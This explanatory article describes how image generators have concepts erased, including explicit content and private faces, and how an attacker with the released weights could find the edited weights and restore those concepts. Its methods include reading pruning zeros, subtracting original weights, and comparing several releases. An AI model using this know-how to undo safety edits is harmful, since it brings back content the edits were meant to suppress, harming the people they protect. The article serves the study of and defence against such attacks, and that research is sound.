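# Recovering erased concepts from image generators when the edited weights are known

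## Concept erasure and the weights it changes

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept may be an object such as a church, a painter's style, a celebrity's face or a kind of explicit content. Researchers also call erasure unlearning, a term from older work on removing the influence of particular training examples. Erasure should remove the concept and leave everything else the model can draw unchanged, but these aims conflict.

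Erasure became popular because the other ways to keep a model from drawing something have weaknesses. A developer can filter the training data and train the model again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 hours of GPU time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a widely used open model, and that the retrained model still produced 417 explicit images on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. A developer can also add a filter that blocks bad outputs, but anyone who has downloaded the model can delete it. Erasure changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to generate every image. Gandikota and colleagues therefore wrote of their method that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

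Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, dispute that kind of assurance for methods that erase a concept by setting weights to zero. They argue that the positions of the zeros, which are visible in the edited weights, are enough to bring the concept back without the original model, training data or retraining. They call this revival. Recovery is the more general word for making an erased model produce the concept again.

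### From noise to image

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. In training, a program mixes an image with random noise, and the model has to predict the noise. To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise, and a program repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the model predicts until an image forms. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, ran 50 such steps per image and found that they usually needed only the first ten to find the weights behind a concept. They took this as a sign that objects and styles take shape early and fine detail later.

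Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, called the latent. It has three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings. The U-Net, the largest of the three, predicts the noise at each step. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels. Most erasure methods edit the U-Net.

The prompt exerts its influence through a comparison. At each step $t$ the U-Net makes one prediction for the latent $z_t$ with the prompt $c$ and another without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

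$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The bracketed difference is roughly what the word "church" adds to a picture. Some erasure methods train the model to move in the opposite direction.

### Weight matrices, rows and neurons

Much of the computation inside the U-Net is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of numbers with one row for each output of a layer and one column for each input. To get an output, the computer multiplies each input by the corresponding weight in the row and adds the products. For example, if a row has the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the output is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1. Setting the first weight to zero lowers the output to 0.1. A mask for this edit is a table of the same shape as the matrix that marks changed weights with 1 and unchanged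 weights with 0, so its entries for this row are 1, 0, 0.

"Neuron" usually means one output of a layer together with the row of weights that feeds it, but papers use the word inconsistently. Chavhan and colleagues call each entry of the matrix a "weight neuron", while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "Unit Neuron" for an entire matrix with its bias terms. The usual sense is the one that matters for recovery, because the surviving weights in a row give some idea of how large the missing ones were.

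Each transformer block in the U-Net has three parts. Self-attention passes information between regions of the image. Cross-attention adds information from the prompt. The feed-forward layer then transforms the result at each position, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these feed-forward layers.

Several methods edit cross-attention. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes how one matrix in these layers turns each word's embedding into a key and a second turns it into a value. Each region of the image supplies a query. Where a query matches a word's key, the model uses that word's value in that region, so a region that is becoming a steeple draws on the value for "church". Editing the key and value matrices therefore changes how a word affects the image, while editing other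 layers changes how the model draws things whether or not the prompt names them.

### What each method does to the weights

Erasure methods differ a good deal in how much of the model they change. The shares below come from Li and colleagues' count of the parameters (weights and the like) that various methods involve when they erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The count leaves out Scissorhands.

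| Method | Treatment of the weights | Share of the model | Shape of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | fine-tunes many layers | 76.49% | spread over whole matrices |
| UCE | computes new key and value matrices | 1.80% | spread over a few whole matrices |
| ConceptPrune | sets selected weights to zero | 0.09% | sparse |
| SalUn | selects weights, then retrains those | 40.31% | confined to a mask, but a large one |
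| Scissorhands | resets selected weights, then retrains the model | not counted | spread over whole matrices |
| SPM | adds small modules | 0.16% | original weights unchanged |

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is the fine-tuning method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed in the first of the works above. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains the edited copy, whenever the prompt names the concept, to match the target

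$$\epsilon(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)],$$

which points away from the concept with a strength $\eta$. It needs only the concept's name and 1,000 training steps. One version, ESD-x, trains the cross-attention layers and suits named artists. The other, ESD-u, trains the remaining layers of the U-Net and suits objects and explicit content, which can turn up without being named. The price is collateral damage: when ESD-u erased Van Gogh, it also removed parts of his style from the work of other artists. In either version the training nudges weights throughout the chosen layers, and nothing in the finished file sets the important changes apart from the trivial ones.

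UCE (Unified Concept Editing) computes new key and value matrices by solving an equation, without any training. With the new matrices, an artist's name, for example, produces the output that the word "art" used to produce, while a list of other concepts keeps its old outputs. The edit takes less than a minute and changes few matrices, but it generally changes every entry in them. This is a property of UCE's particular equation, since *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a cross-attention edit of the same general kind that returns a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero.

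ConceptPrune is a pruning-based unlearning method, meaning that it zeroes the weights most closely tied to a concept. Chavhan and colleagues compare how strongly each weight in the second feed-forward matrix contributes when a prompt includes the concept and when it does not, then zero those that contribute distinctly more when it does. These make up less than 3% of the feed-forward weights they considered and about 0.12% of the whole model. This is the simplest case for an attacker, because the edit is small, all other weights keep their exact original values, and zeros are easy to see.

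*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) also begin by selecting weights, but *SalUn* changes only the selected weights, while *Scissorhands* goes on to retrain the whole model. *SalUn* selects the weights that matter for the concept using gradients, which measure how much the model's error changes with each weight. By Li and colleagues' count, this mask of selected weights contains 429.76 million weights, exactly half of the U-Net. *Scissorhands* resets the most sensitive weights to random values before retraining the model to repair the damage. Comparing the final weights with the originals would therefore show changes everywhere, including in weights that were never selected.

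The last group of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new modules to the model. SPM trains small one-dimensional adapters, Receler inserts adapters after the cross-attention layers, and CPE adds gates that respond to the chosen concept. While such a module remains separate, deleting it restores the original model, so there is nothing to estimate. If a developer merges it into the existing matrices, the edit becomes another change spread over whole matrices.

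### Measuring erasure and recovery

The standard test for erased objects uses an image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows. Researchers generate several hundred images of the erased class, commonly 500, and report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the intended class. They repeat the test on classes that should have been preserved. Zhang and colleagues report that erasing churches with ConceptPrune lowered accuracy on churches from 86% to 8% and accuracy on the preserved classes from 94% to 78%. A successful recovery raises accuracy on churches back towards 86% without further lowering accuracy on the preserved classes.

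The original model's score, which is the ceiling, was 71% for chain saws and 100% for starfish. The classifier is also noisy. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which it had recognised the concept in five images out of five, yet on those prompts it still failed to find a tench, a kind of fish, in 32% of the unedited model's images. Top-1 accuracy on a handful of preserved classes is also weak evidence of how erasure affects closely related concepts. When Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of dog, they also erased a few related breeds. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by checking 100 words close in meaning to each target. It also uses about 10,000 varied prompts per concept, where many earlier evaluations used fewer than ten, and translates some of them into five other languages, since a model may stop producing churches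 for the prompt "church" but still produce them for "église".

Style is harder to classify, so researchers use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space where matching pairs lie close together. CLIP similarity measures how close a generated image lies to its prompt. A companion measure, the CLIP score, rises as more of the edited model's images match their prompts less well than the original model's images do. Low similarity and a high score indicate erasure, and recovery reverses both. But a typical test prompt names a painting as well as a painter, so an image with the right subject in the wrong style still matches the prompt fairly well. Erasure can therefore lower similarity only slightly. For five painters, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 0.31 before erasure and 0.25 after. Chavhan and colleagues, using the same method, painters and scale, report a fall from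 0.42 to 0.27, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Human judgement is a useful check. In the ESD study, Gandikota and colleagues showed participants five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked them to rate its similarity to those works from 1 to 5.

For explicit content, researchers run a nudity detector over images generated from a fixed set of prompts and count the detections. These counts depend heavily on the set-up. On the same 4,703 prompts, Zhang and colleagues count 461 detections for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Chavhan and colleagues count 796. Moon and colleagues found that their general-purpose detectors, built on visual question-answering models, were correct in only 76% to 85% of cases for styles and well-known characters. Li and colleagues add that an attack can raise the detection rate merely by fooling the detector,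 so they also check whether the image matches its prompt.

A broken model also scores well on all of these tests. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the erasure method SAeUron removed its targets in 100% of images, but CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100), which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 25.75 to 14.07 on ordinary prompts. Most studies therefore also report image quality on everyday captions, often using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID; lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

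A deeper limit is that all these measures evaluate only outputs. Fan and colleagues explain that the gold standard in the wider field of unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. No such model is available for "church", a concept that appears in an unknown subset of billions of training images. A low score shows that the erased model does not draw churches in response to ordinary prompts, but the weights may still contain most of what is needed to draw one, and a recovery attack tests whether they do.

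### The argument in four premises

Zhang and colleagues' attack assumes full access to the erased model's weights and prior knowledge of which concept was erased. Under those assumptions, the argument that knowing which weights were edited is enough to recover the concept depends on four premises. The first three are needed for any recovery of this kind, and the fourth extends the conclusion beyond pruning.

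1. **An attacker can know the edit locations.** Zeros stand out in a released model. Retrained weights do not stand out in the same way, so for other methods the locations have to come from somewhere else.
2. **The remaining weights are enough to estimate the missing ones.** The surviving entries of a matrix must follow patterns regular enough to fill the gaps, with no help from the original model, training data or retraining.
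3. **Rough estimates restore the concept.** The estimates may get many sizes wrong as long as enough of the plus and minus signs are right. Zhang and colleagues report that average accuracy on twelve erased objects rose from 8% to 54% on this basis.
4. **The result holds however the erasure method altered the weights.** Recovery should work whether a method zeroed the selected weights or retrained them, "regardless of how the weights are manipulated", in the words of Zhang and colleagues.

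## What an attacker can know about edit locations

An attacker knows the edit locations of an erased model if the attacker can mark every weight as changed or unchanged. Write $W$ for a weight matrix in the original model, $W'$ for the same matrix in the erased model and $M$ for the mask. Then

$$M_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } W'_{ij} \neq W_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The mask shows only the positions of the edited weights. If pruning zeroes the first weight in the row 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, an attacker with the mask knows that this weight changed, but not its original sign (positive) or magnitude (0.5). The mask also doesn't identify the erased concept, which could be a church or a golf ball.

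An attacker could know the location and original magnitude of every pruned weight and still gain nothing without knowing the signs. When Zhang and colleagues restored the true magnitudes with random signs, the classifier recognised the erased objects even less often than when the weights were zero.

Knowing which matrices a developer edited tells an attacker less than knowing which weights within them changed. Anyone who has read the ConceptPrune paper knows which matrices the method prunes, but still has to find the few weights it set to zero. How hard that is depends on what else the attacker has.

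| What the attacker holds | Way to the edit locations | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Erased model and original model | Subtract one from the other | The original is available |
| Erased model only | Look for conspicuous values | The edit leaves a visible trace |
| Erased model and the name of the unlearning method | Run the method's selection step again | The step selects the same weights in the erased model |
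| Several releases made from one withheld original | Compare the releases | The releases carry different edits |

### Zeros as a side channel

In computer security, a side channel is a by-product of a system's operation from which an attacker can learn a secret. For example, if a chip takes slightly longer to process some secret keys than others, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the chip, even if its outputs reveal nothing about it. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to pruning, in which a developer disables weights by setting them to zero, because the zeros also mark where the disabled weights were. The comparison is a little loose, because the attacker can read the zeros in the developer's published file without measuring anything.

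Finding the pruned weights takes a line or two of code. Training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so nearly all the zeros in a matrix are pruned weights. This works less well if the model contains zeros for other reasons. Some developers prune a model to make it smaller, and rounding the weights to 4 bits to save memory turns many small weights into zeros. A developer can also hide the zeros with random noise, a defence that Zhang and colleagues themselves propose.

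Erasure by retraining does not set weights to zero, but an edit can stand out in other ways. The best evidence comes from language models. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model, such as the name that follows "The chancellor of Germany is". They wanted to help defenders undo malicious edits. Their defender has the edited weights but not the original values or the content of the edit, and an attacker who has only an erased model is in the same position.

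Their main experiments use an editing method called ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. In a rank-one matrix every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Any matrix is a sum of such patterns, and a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds them and sorts them by strength:

$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

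An edit must be strong to override what the model learned in training, so Youssef and colleagues expected to find it among the strongest patterns. In GPT2-XL, an older model, the first pattern matched the edit almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several patterns.

One study tried to reverse edits by deleting the strongest $k$ patterns and keeping the rest. It tested 310 edits per model and checked whether the model's next word was again the one it would have produced before the edit. At the best $k$, the original word returned in 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. About a quarter of the inserted facts survived in Qwen2.5.

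In these tests Youssef and colleagues knew which matrix contained the edit, but they also looked for a way to find it. They had the models continue 100 passages from Wikipedia while $k$ ran from 0 to 15, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36. A higher count is a usable sign that somebody has edited a matrix, but it doesn't identify individual edited weights, and ROME changes the whole matrix anyway. The results show that an attacker can sometimes undo an edit without the original weights, but not that an attacker can find the edit locations in a fine-tuned image generator, where the change need not be a single strong pattern.

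### Subtracting the original

An attacker who has the original model can compute the weight difference $W' - W$ directly. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an attacker. In its scenario, a publisher takes a public model, erases an undisclosed set of concepts with a published method and releases the result. The attacker subtracts each original matrix from its released version and keeps the matrices whose change, relative to the size of the matrix, exceeds $10^{-8}$. This threshold only removes numerical noise, since the smallest real change in the paper's experiments was about 10,000 times larger.

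Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones works for any method that alters weights in place, including fine-tuning, and gives the attacker the location, sign and magnitude of each change. But the locations are of no use for recovery, because an attacker who has the original weights already has a model that draws the concept. For methods such as ESD, the locations are also uninformative, since the mask of changed weights is almost all ones.

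An attacker cannot tell from the original model alone which concept the publisher erased. Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that removes a few people's faces for privacy reasons. The original model can draw these people, but it can also draw many others, and nothing in it identifies those who asked for protection. Their method, TRACER, uses the difference between the original and edited weights to identify the erased concepts.

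### Recomputing the mask

Erasure methods are usually public, often with code. An attacker who knows that a developer used *SalUn* could try to obtain the same mask by rerunning its selection step. But *SalUn* selects weights by computing gradients on the original model, and this attacker has only the erased one. Erasure changed the selected weights to alter the model's response to the concept, which probably changed the gradients too. Experiments would be needed to measure how much the two masks overlap.

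An attacker who reruns an erasure method's selection procedure on the erased model can miss the edited weights. ConceptPrune, for example, selects weights that contribute strongly when the prompt names the concept, and sets them to zero. A zeroed weight contributes nothing, so the same procedure would skip the pruned weights in the erased model. The attacker can still find them by looking for zeros, but this doesn't work if the weights were retrained instead.

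Recomputing a gradient mask also requires images of the concept, so the attack is no longer data-free. This is a small obstacle for a concept like churches, since pictures of them are easy to find. The attacker must also know or guess the developer's settings, such as the share of weights to select.

The only direct evidence on this route comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested their attack on *SalUn* and *Scissorhands* by pruning the weights that each method identifies as critical and then estimating them. They do not state whether they identified those weights in the original model or the erased one. If they used the original, the experiment shows that recovery works for someone who already has the right mask, but not whether an attacker without the original could get one.

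### Comparing several releases

Developers often publish more than one version of a model. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several versions can be enough to reconstruct an original the developer never released.

Their attack applies to models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds to each weight matrix a matrix of low rank, meaning a sum of a few rank-one patterns. Once the developer has merged this addition, nobody can read it off a single release. With $n$ releases, however, each matrix has the form

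$$W'_i = W + D_i, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(D_i) \leq r, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $W$ is the same in all of them and only the addition $D_i$ differs. The algorithm looks for the $W$ and the $D_i$ that fit the releases best:

1. Take the average of all the releases as a first guess at $W$.
2. Subtract the guess from each release and keep only the $r$ strongest patterns of the result. These are the current estimates of the $D_i$.
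3. Subtract each $D_i$ from its release and average what remains. This is the new guess at $W$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

The procedure requires no data and doesn't involve running the model. Horwitz and colleagues tested it on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had uploaded to a public marketplace. Five versions were enough to recover the original weights with a typical squared error of about $10^{-18}$, compared with about $10^{-8}$ for simple averaging. Images from the recovered model were nearly identical to the original's, with an LPIPS distance of 0.009, compared with 0.482 for averaging. LPIPS measures visual difference, and 0 means no difference. For Mistral-7B, a language model, they used 12 versions from a first stage of fine-tuning and 8 from a second stage that trained the model on human preferences.

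The conditions are strict, but an attacker can check some of them. All the releases must come from the same original. When Horwitz and colleagues added a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the set, its difference from every other release had full rank, which showed that it came from a different original. The attacker also needs the rank of each addition, and can estimate it because the difference between two releases has a rank of at most $r_i + r_j$, the sum of the ranks of their additions. This estimate was correct in all of the hundreds of combinations tested.

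The rank must also be low enough for the number of releases and the size of the matrices. On a small image classifier, raising the rank from 8 to 32 with the number of releases fixed multiplied the error by more than a million. The method does not work for full fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in every direction, and Horwitz and colleagues call this "probably" the hardest case.

The algorithm recovers whatever the releases have in common, so the attack also requires that the developer erased the concept separately for each release, starting from the original model. If a company instead erases churches once and then makes five variants of the erased model, the algorithm recovers the erased model, and churches stay erased. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of base models whose developer had used LoRA for safety training separately on each release.

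Several releases of the same model also reveal something about edit locations. Horwitz and colleagues point out that layers that were not fine-tuned are identical in all versions, so comparing the versions shows which layers changed. Comparing pruned models would reveal much more. If a company pruned churches from one copy of a model and golf balls from another, and published both, the second copy would usually still have the original weight wherever the first has a zero. An attacker could copy those weights into the first without estimating anything, except at the few positions zeroed in both.

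### If the original is public

An obvious objection to the experiments on image generators is that nearly all of them use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and anyone can download the originals. Somebody who wants pictures of churches therefore has no reason to repair a model from which a researcher has removed them. Runway has taken down its page offering version 1.5, but copies remain on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including a user's archival re-upload (*Stable Diffusion v1.5*) and a mirror of the old page (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). The repaired model is also worse, since Zhang and colleagues report 63% accuracy on churches after their attack, compared with 86% for the original.

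The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are public, so an attacker does not need to recover them. Researchers find the public model useful because they need the original weights to check their results. Zhang and colleagues, for example, needed them to count how many signs they had estimated correctly. The experiments stand in for cases where the attacker does not have the original, which are the only cases where location-based recovery matters. Even a company that improves a public model before pruning it would probably gain little protection from keeping the improved version private, because the public weights would be a good guess at the missing ones.

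Some companies withhold the original model when they release an edited one. Black Forest Labs, a German and American developer of image generators, publishes the weights of some of its models. *FLUX.2* (2025) describes the company's open model FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, as "derived from the FLUX.2 base model", which is not among the releases that the company lists. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of fine-tuning before release to suppress certain concepts, mainly unlawful explicit content. An outside firm tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints (saved states of the model during development), and the company reports that its fine-tuning reduced the rate of violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The company released only the final versions, so an attacker who wanted the suppressed concepts back could not simply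 download an earlier one.

This case matches the threat in that the weights are open and the original is not. But Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its models and does not describe any pruning, so an attacker should not expect zeros that mark the edit. Comparing releases would not help much either, because the five open models come in three sizes and their matrices do not all have the same dimensions. The company also filters its training data, and no attack on the weights can recover what the original never learned. It acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to people who modify the model. The attack by Zhang and colleagues would apply to a company that releases models in the same way but chooses pruning, which is quick and needs no training.

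### The assumptions of the central study

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker who holds only the erased model, and they state three limits on their results.

The attacker has full access to the weights, as anyone does with an open release. When a company runs the model on its own servers, customers can only send prompts and receive images, so they cannot see or replace the zeroed weights.

The attack assumes that the developer has erased a single concept. If a developer prunes churches, golf balls and parachutes from the same model, an attacker can't tell which zeros belong to which concept. The attacker might fill in all the zeros at once, but more zeros leave fewer surviving weights to estimate from, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

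The attacker knows the concept in advance. The calculation does not use this knowledge, because it fills the zeros in the same way whatever they once encoded. But the attacker needs the concept's name to write a prompt for it and to check whether the recovery has worked. The attack keeps only a share of the estimated weights, those with the largest magnitudes, and the best share differs by concept. Among the shares that Zhang and colleagues tried, it was 80% for golf balls, 60% for churches and 40% for gas pumps. To choose the share by comparing the resulting images, the attacker has to know what to look for.

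## Methods for locating the weights tied to a concept

Zhang and colleagues' broadest claim is that the attack works "once the critical concept-related weights in diffusion models are identified". A localisation method finds those weights by scoring how strongly parts of a model are tied to a concept. A developer runs it on the original model to decide what to edit. An attacker who can't see the edit would have to run it on the erased model, and whether that works depends on what the score measures.

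### Weight size times input activity

ConceptPrune borrows its score from Wanda, a method for making language models smaller. Wanda multiplies the magnitude of a weight by the typical size of the input it acts on:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 .$$

Here $X_j$ holds the values of input $j$ over all the test prompts, and its norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A large weight gets a low score if its input stays near zero, and a tiny weight gets a low score even if its input is often large. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row to shrink a model, whereas Chavhan and colleagues delete the highest-scoring ones.

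The top of the ranking also contains weights that matter for every picture, so they compute the score twice, with two sets of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh's style, a target prompt might be "a cat in Van Gogh style" and its reference prompt "a cat", both with the same starting noise. Write $S^*$ for the target score and $S$ for the reference score. At denoising step $t$, a weight enters the mask if it passes two tests:

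$$M_t[i,j] = 1 \ \text{ if } S^*_{ij} \text{ is in the top } k\% \text{ of row } i \ \text{ and } \ S^*_{ij} > S_{ij}.$$

The row 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 from earlier shows how this works, with made-up input norms.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Input norm, target prompts | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Input norm, reference prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Target score | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
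| Reference score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If $k$ allows one weight per row, the first weight is selected because its target score of 2.0 is the highest in the row and exceeds its reference score of 0.5. A larger $k$ would not change this row, because the second weight scores lower with the concept than without it and the third scores the same in both cases. The pruned row is 0, −0.2, 0.1.

Both scores include the magnitude $|W_{ij}|$, so it cancels out of the second test, which compares only the input norms. An input with a larger norm on church prompts passes that test for every row of the matrix. The pruned weights should therefore cluster in certain columns, and within a row they will tend to be the larger ones.

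The mask differs from step to step as the picture takes shape. Chavhan and colleagues merge the masks of the early steps, usually the first ten, and zero every weight that appears in any of them:

$$\hat{W} = W \odot \neg\,(M_T \vee M_{T-1} \vee \dots \vee M_{T-\hat{t}}),$$

where $\vee$ means "or", $\neg$ means "not", $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\hat{t}$ sets how many steps count. The merged mask can cover more than $k\%$ of a row, since different steps can select different weights. Even so, it covers only about 0.12% of the whole model.

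### Gradient scores

*SalUn* scores each weight by the size of its gradient. Its mask is

$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta)\right|_{\theta=\theta_o}\right| \geq \gamma\right),$$

where $\ell_f$ is the forgetting loss, $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights, $\gamma$ is a threshold, and $\mathbb{1}$ gives 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. For image generators, the forgetting loss is the ordinary training error, the gap between predicted and actual noise, measured on images of the concept. Fan and colleagues set the threshold at the median, so the mask covers half of the weights whether the concept is broad or narrow.

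This score ignores the size of the weight itself. *Scissorhands* includes it, because its score estimates what would happen if the weight were zero:

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta \text{ with } \theta_j = 0)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right].$$

Calculating exactly how much the error would change if each weight were set to zero would need a separate pass through the data for every weight. The approximation assumes that the error changes in a straight line between the weight's current value and zero. The change is then the slope (the gradient) times the distance (the weight), and one pass through the data gives the scores for all weights. Wu and Harandi call this connection sensitivity and credit it to SNIP, an earlier pruning method. They write that any other way of finding important weights could replace it. They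 also found that a small sample of the concept's data can be enough. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification dataset, they computed the scores from about 3% of the data to be forgotten.

The two gradient scores can rank the weights in the same row differently. Suppose the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 have gradients 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. *SalUn* ranks the third weight highest because it has the largest gradient. *Scissorhands* multiplies each gradient by its weight, which gives 0.10, −0.02 and 0.06, so it ranks the first weight highest. An attacker who knows that a developer "edited the important weights" still needs to know which definition of importance the developer used.

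### Comparing activations and learning a mask

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, looked for the neurons that an erasure had silenced. They ran the same prompts through the original model and a model erased with ESD, and measured how far each neuron's activation, meaning its output, had dropped:

$$\rho_{l,i,t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^*_{l,i} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{z}_{l,i} \rVert_1\right].$$

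Here $z^*_{l,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ of the original model at step $t$, $\tilde{z}_{l,i}$ is the same neuron's activation in the erased model, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values over all positions in the image. They called the five neurons with the largest drop in each layer "concept neurons". In models from which ESD had erased churches, Van Gogh's style or nudity, these neurons were less active but not disabled. They reacted more strongly than other neurons to adversarial prompts, which an attacker has optimised to bring the concept back.

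This comparison requires the original model, so an attacker who has only the erased model cannot use it. It also locates whole neurons, each with a row of weights, without showing which weights in the row matter. Yang and colleagues chose not to prune the neurons they found, because a neuron that responds to one concept may also contribute to others, such as a colour or a material.

They learned a mask over individual weights instead. Their method multiplies every weight by a mask entry between 0 and 1, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only the mask, using an existing erasure objective such as ESD's:

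$$\min_M \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta^* \odot M).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights. All mask entries start close to 1, and after training the method zeroes the weights whose entries have fallen below a threshold, usually 0.5. The mask is closely related to connection sensitivity because, by the chain rule, the gradient for mask entry $j$ is $\theta^*_j$ times the gradient for the weight. The first training step therefore uses the same product as *Scissorhands*, but with a different error. Later steps recompute this product as other weights shrink, so a learned mask, unlike a score computed once, can account for weights that matter only in combination.

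### Whole modules and blocks

Some methods from 2026 locate much larger units. CeFlune, an erasure method from Li and colleagues, scores whole linear modules, each consisting of a weight matrix and its bias terms. Its procedure comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune compares the model's activity on a prompt such as "parachute" with its activity on an empty prompt.

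The response of module $l$ at step $t$ to prompt $q$ is

$$a_l(t,q) = \psi(h^{\text{out}}_l) - \psi(h^{\text{in}}_l),$$

where $h^{\text{in}}_l$ and $h^{\text{out}}_l$ are what goes into the module and what comes out. The statistic $\psi$ is large when many entries are active to a similar degree and small when a few dominate, so the response measures how much the module spreads activity out or concentrates it. Li and colleagues record this at every denoising step and average over 60 random starts, which gives one curve for the concept and another for the empty prompt. If the two curves show no statistically significant rank correlation, the module counts as responsive to the concept.

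For parachutes, this selected six of the 264 linear modules in Stable Diffusion 1.4, containing 11.17 million parameters. ConceptPrune edits more modules (16) but far fewer parameters (0.99 million). After Li and colleagues retrained the six modules, parachutes disappeared from all the test images, but CLIP similarity on ordinary captions fell from 25.75 to 19.58, so the modules that respond to parachutes are evidently also used to generate much other content. CLIP similarity stayed above 25 for the five other concepts they erased this way.

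Li and colleagues also describe related approaches. One locates a concept in particular blocks of a diffusion transformer, the architecture that has replaced the U-Net in many newer generators, and fine-tunes those blocks. Another, RAZOR, uses gradients to rank modules of the text encoder.

Methods that identify only whole weight matrices are of little help to an attacker who wants to estimate missing weights. The attacker estimates them from the surrounding entries in the same matrix, and a mask that marks the whole matrix leaves no entries to use.

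### Running a locator on the erased model

If an attacker reruns one of these methods after the erasure, the result depends on how the method scores edited weights. The result is easiest to work out for pruned weights.

| Method | Result for a weight that is now zero | What a rerun needs besides the erased model |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | Score of 0, so never selected | Prompts |
| *Scissorhands* | Score of 0 | Images of the concept |
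| Learned mask | No effect on the error, so the mask keeps it | Prompts |
| *SalUn* | Any score, possibly a high one | Images of the concept |
| Activation difference | No score for single weights | The original model |
| CeFlune | No score for single weights | Prompts |

In the worked row, pruning left weights of 0, −0.2 and 0.1. If the inputs stay the same, the target scores are now 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The third weight now scores highest, but it still scores no higher with the concept than without it, so the rerun selects nothing. In other rows, the rerun will select the weights with the next-highest scores, which the developer never changed. In both cases it misses the pruned weights, which can be identified only by their zero values.

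Pruning preserves the input norms better than the scores. ConceptPrune changes only the second feed-forward matrix, whose inputs come from the first. At the first denoising step, no pruned weight comes before the earliest of these layers, so its inputs respond to the concept exactly as they did before pruning. The first input in the example still has norms of 4 and 1. If a developer disguised the zeros, an attacker could use the norms to find suspicious columns, but not to tell which entries in a column the developer had cut, because that depended on the weights' original magnitudes.

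*SalUn*'s score can identify weights that have been set to zero, because a zeroed weight can still have a large gradient. The gradient's sign would also suggest which way to move the weight to reduce the error on churches. But an attacker who follows gradients on church images is already starting to retrain the model.

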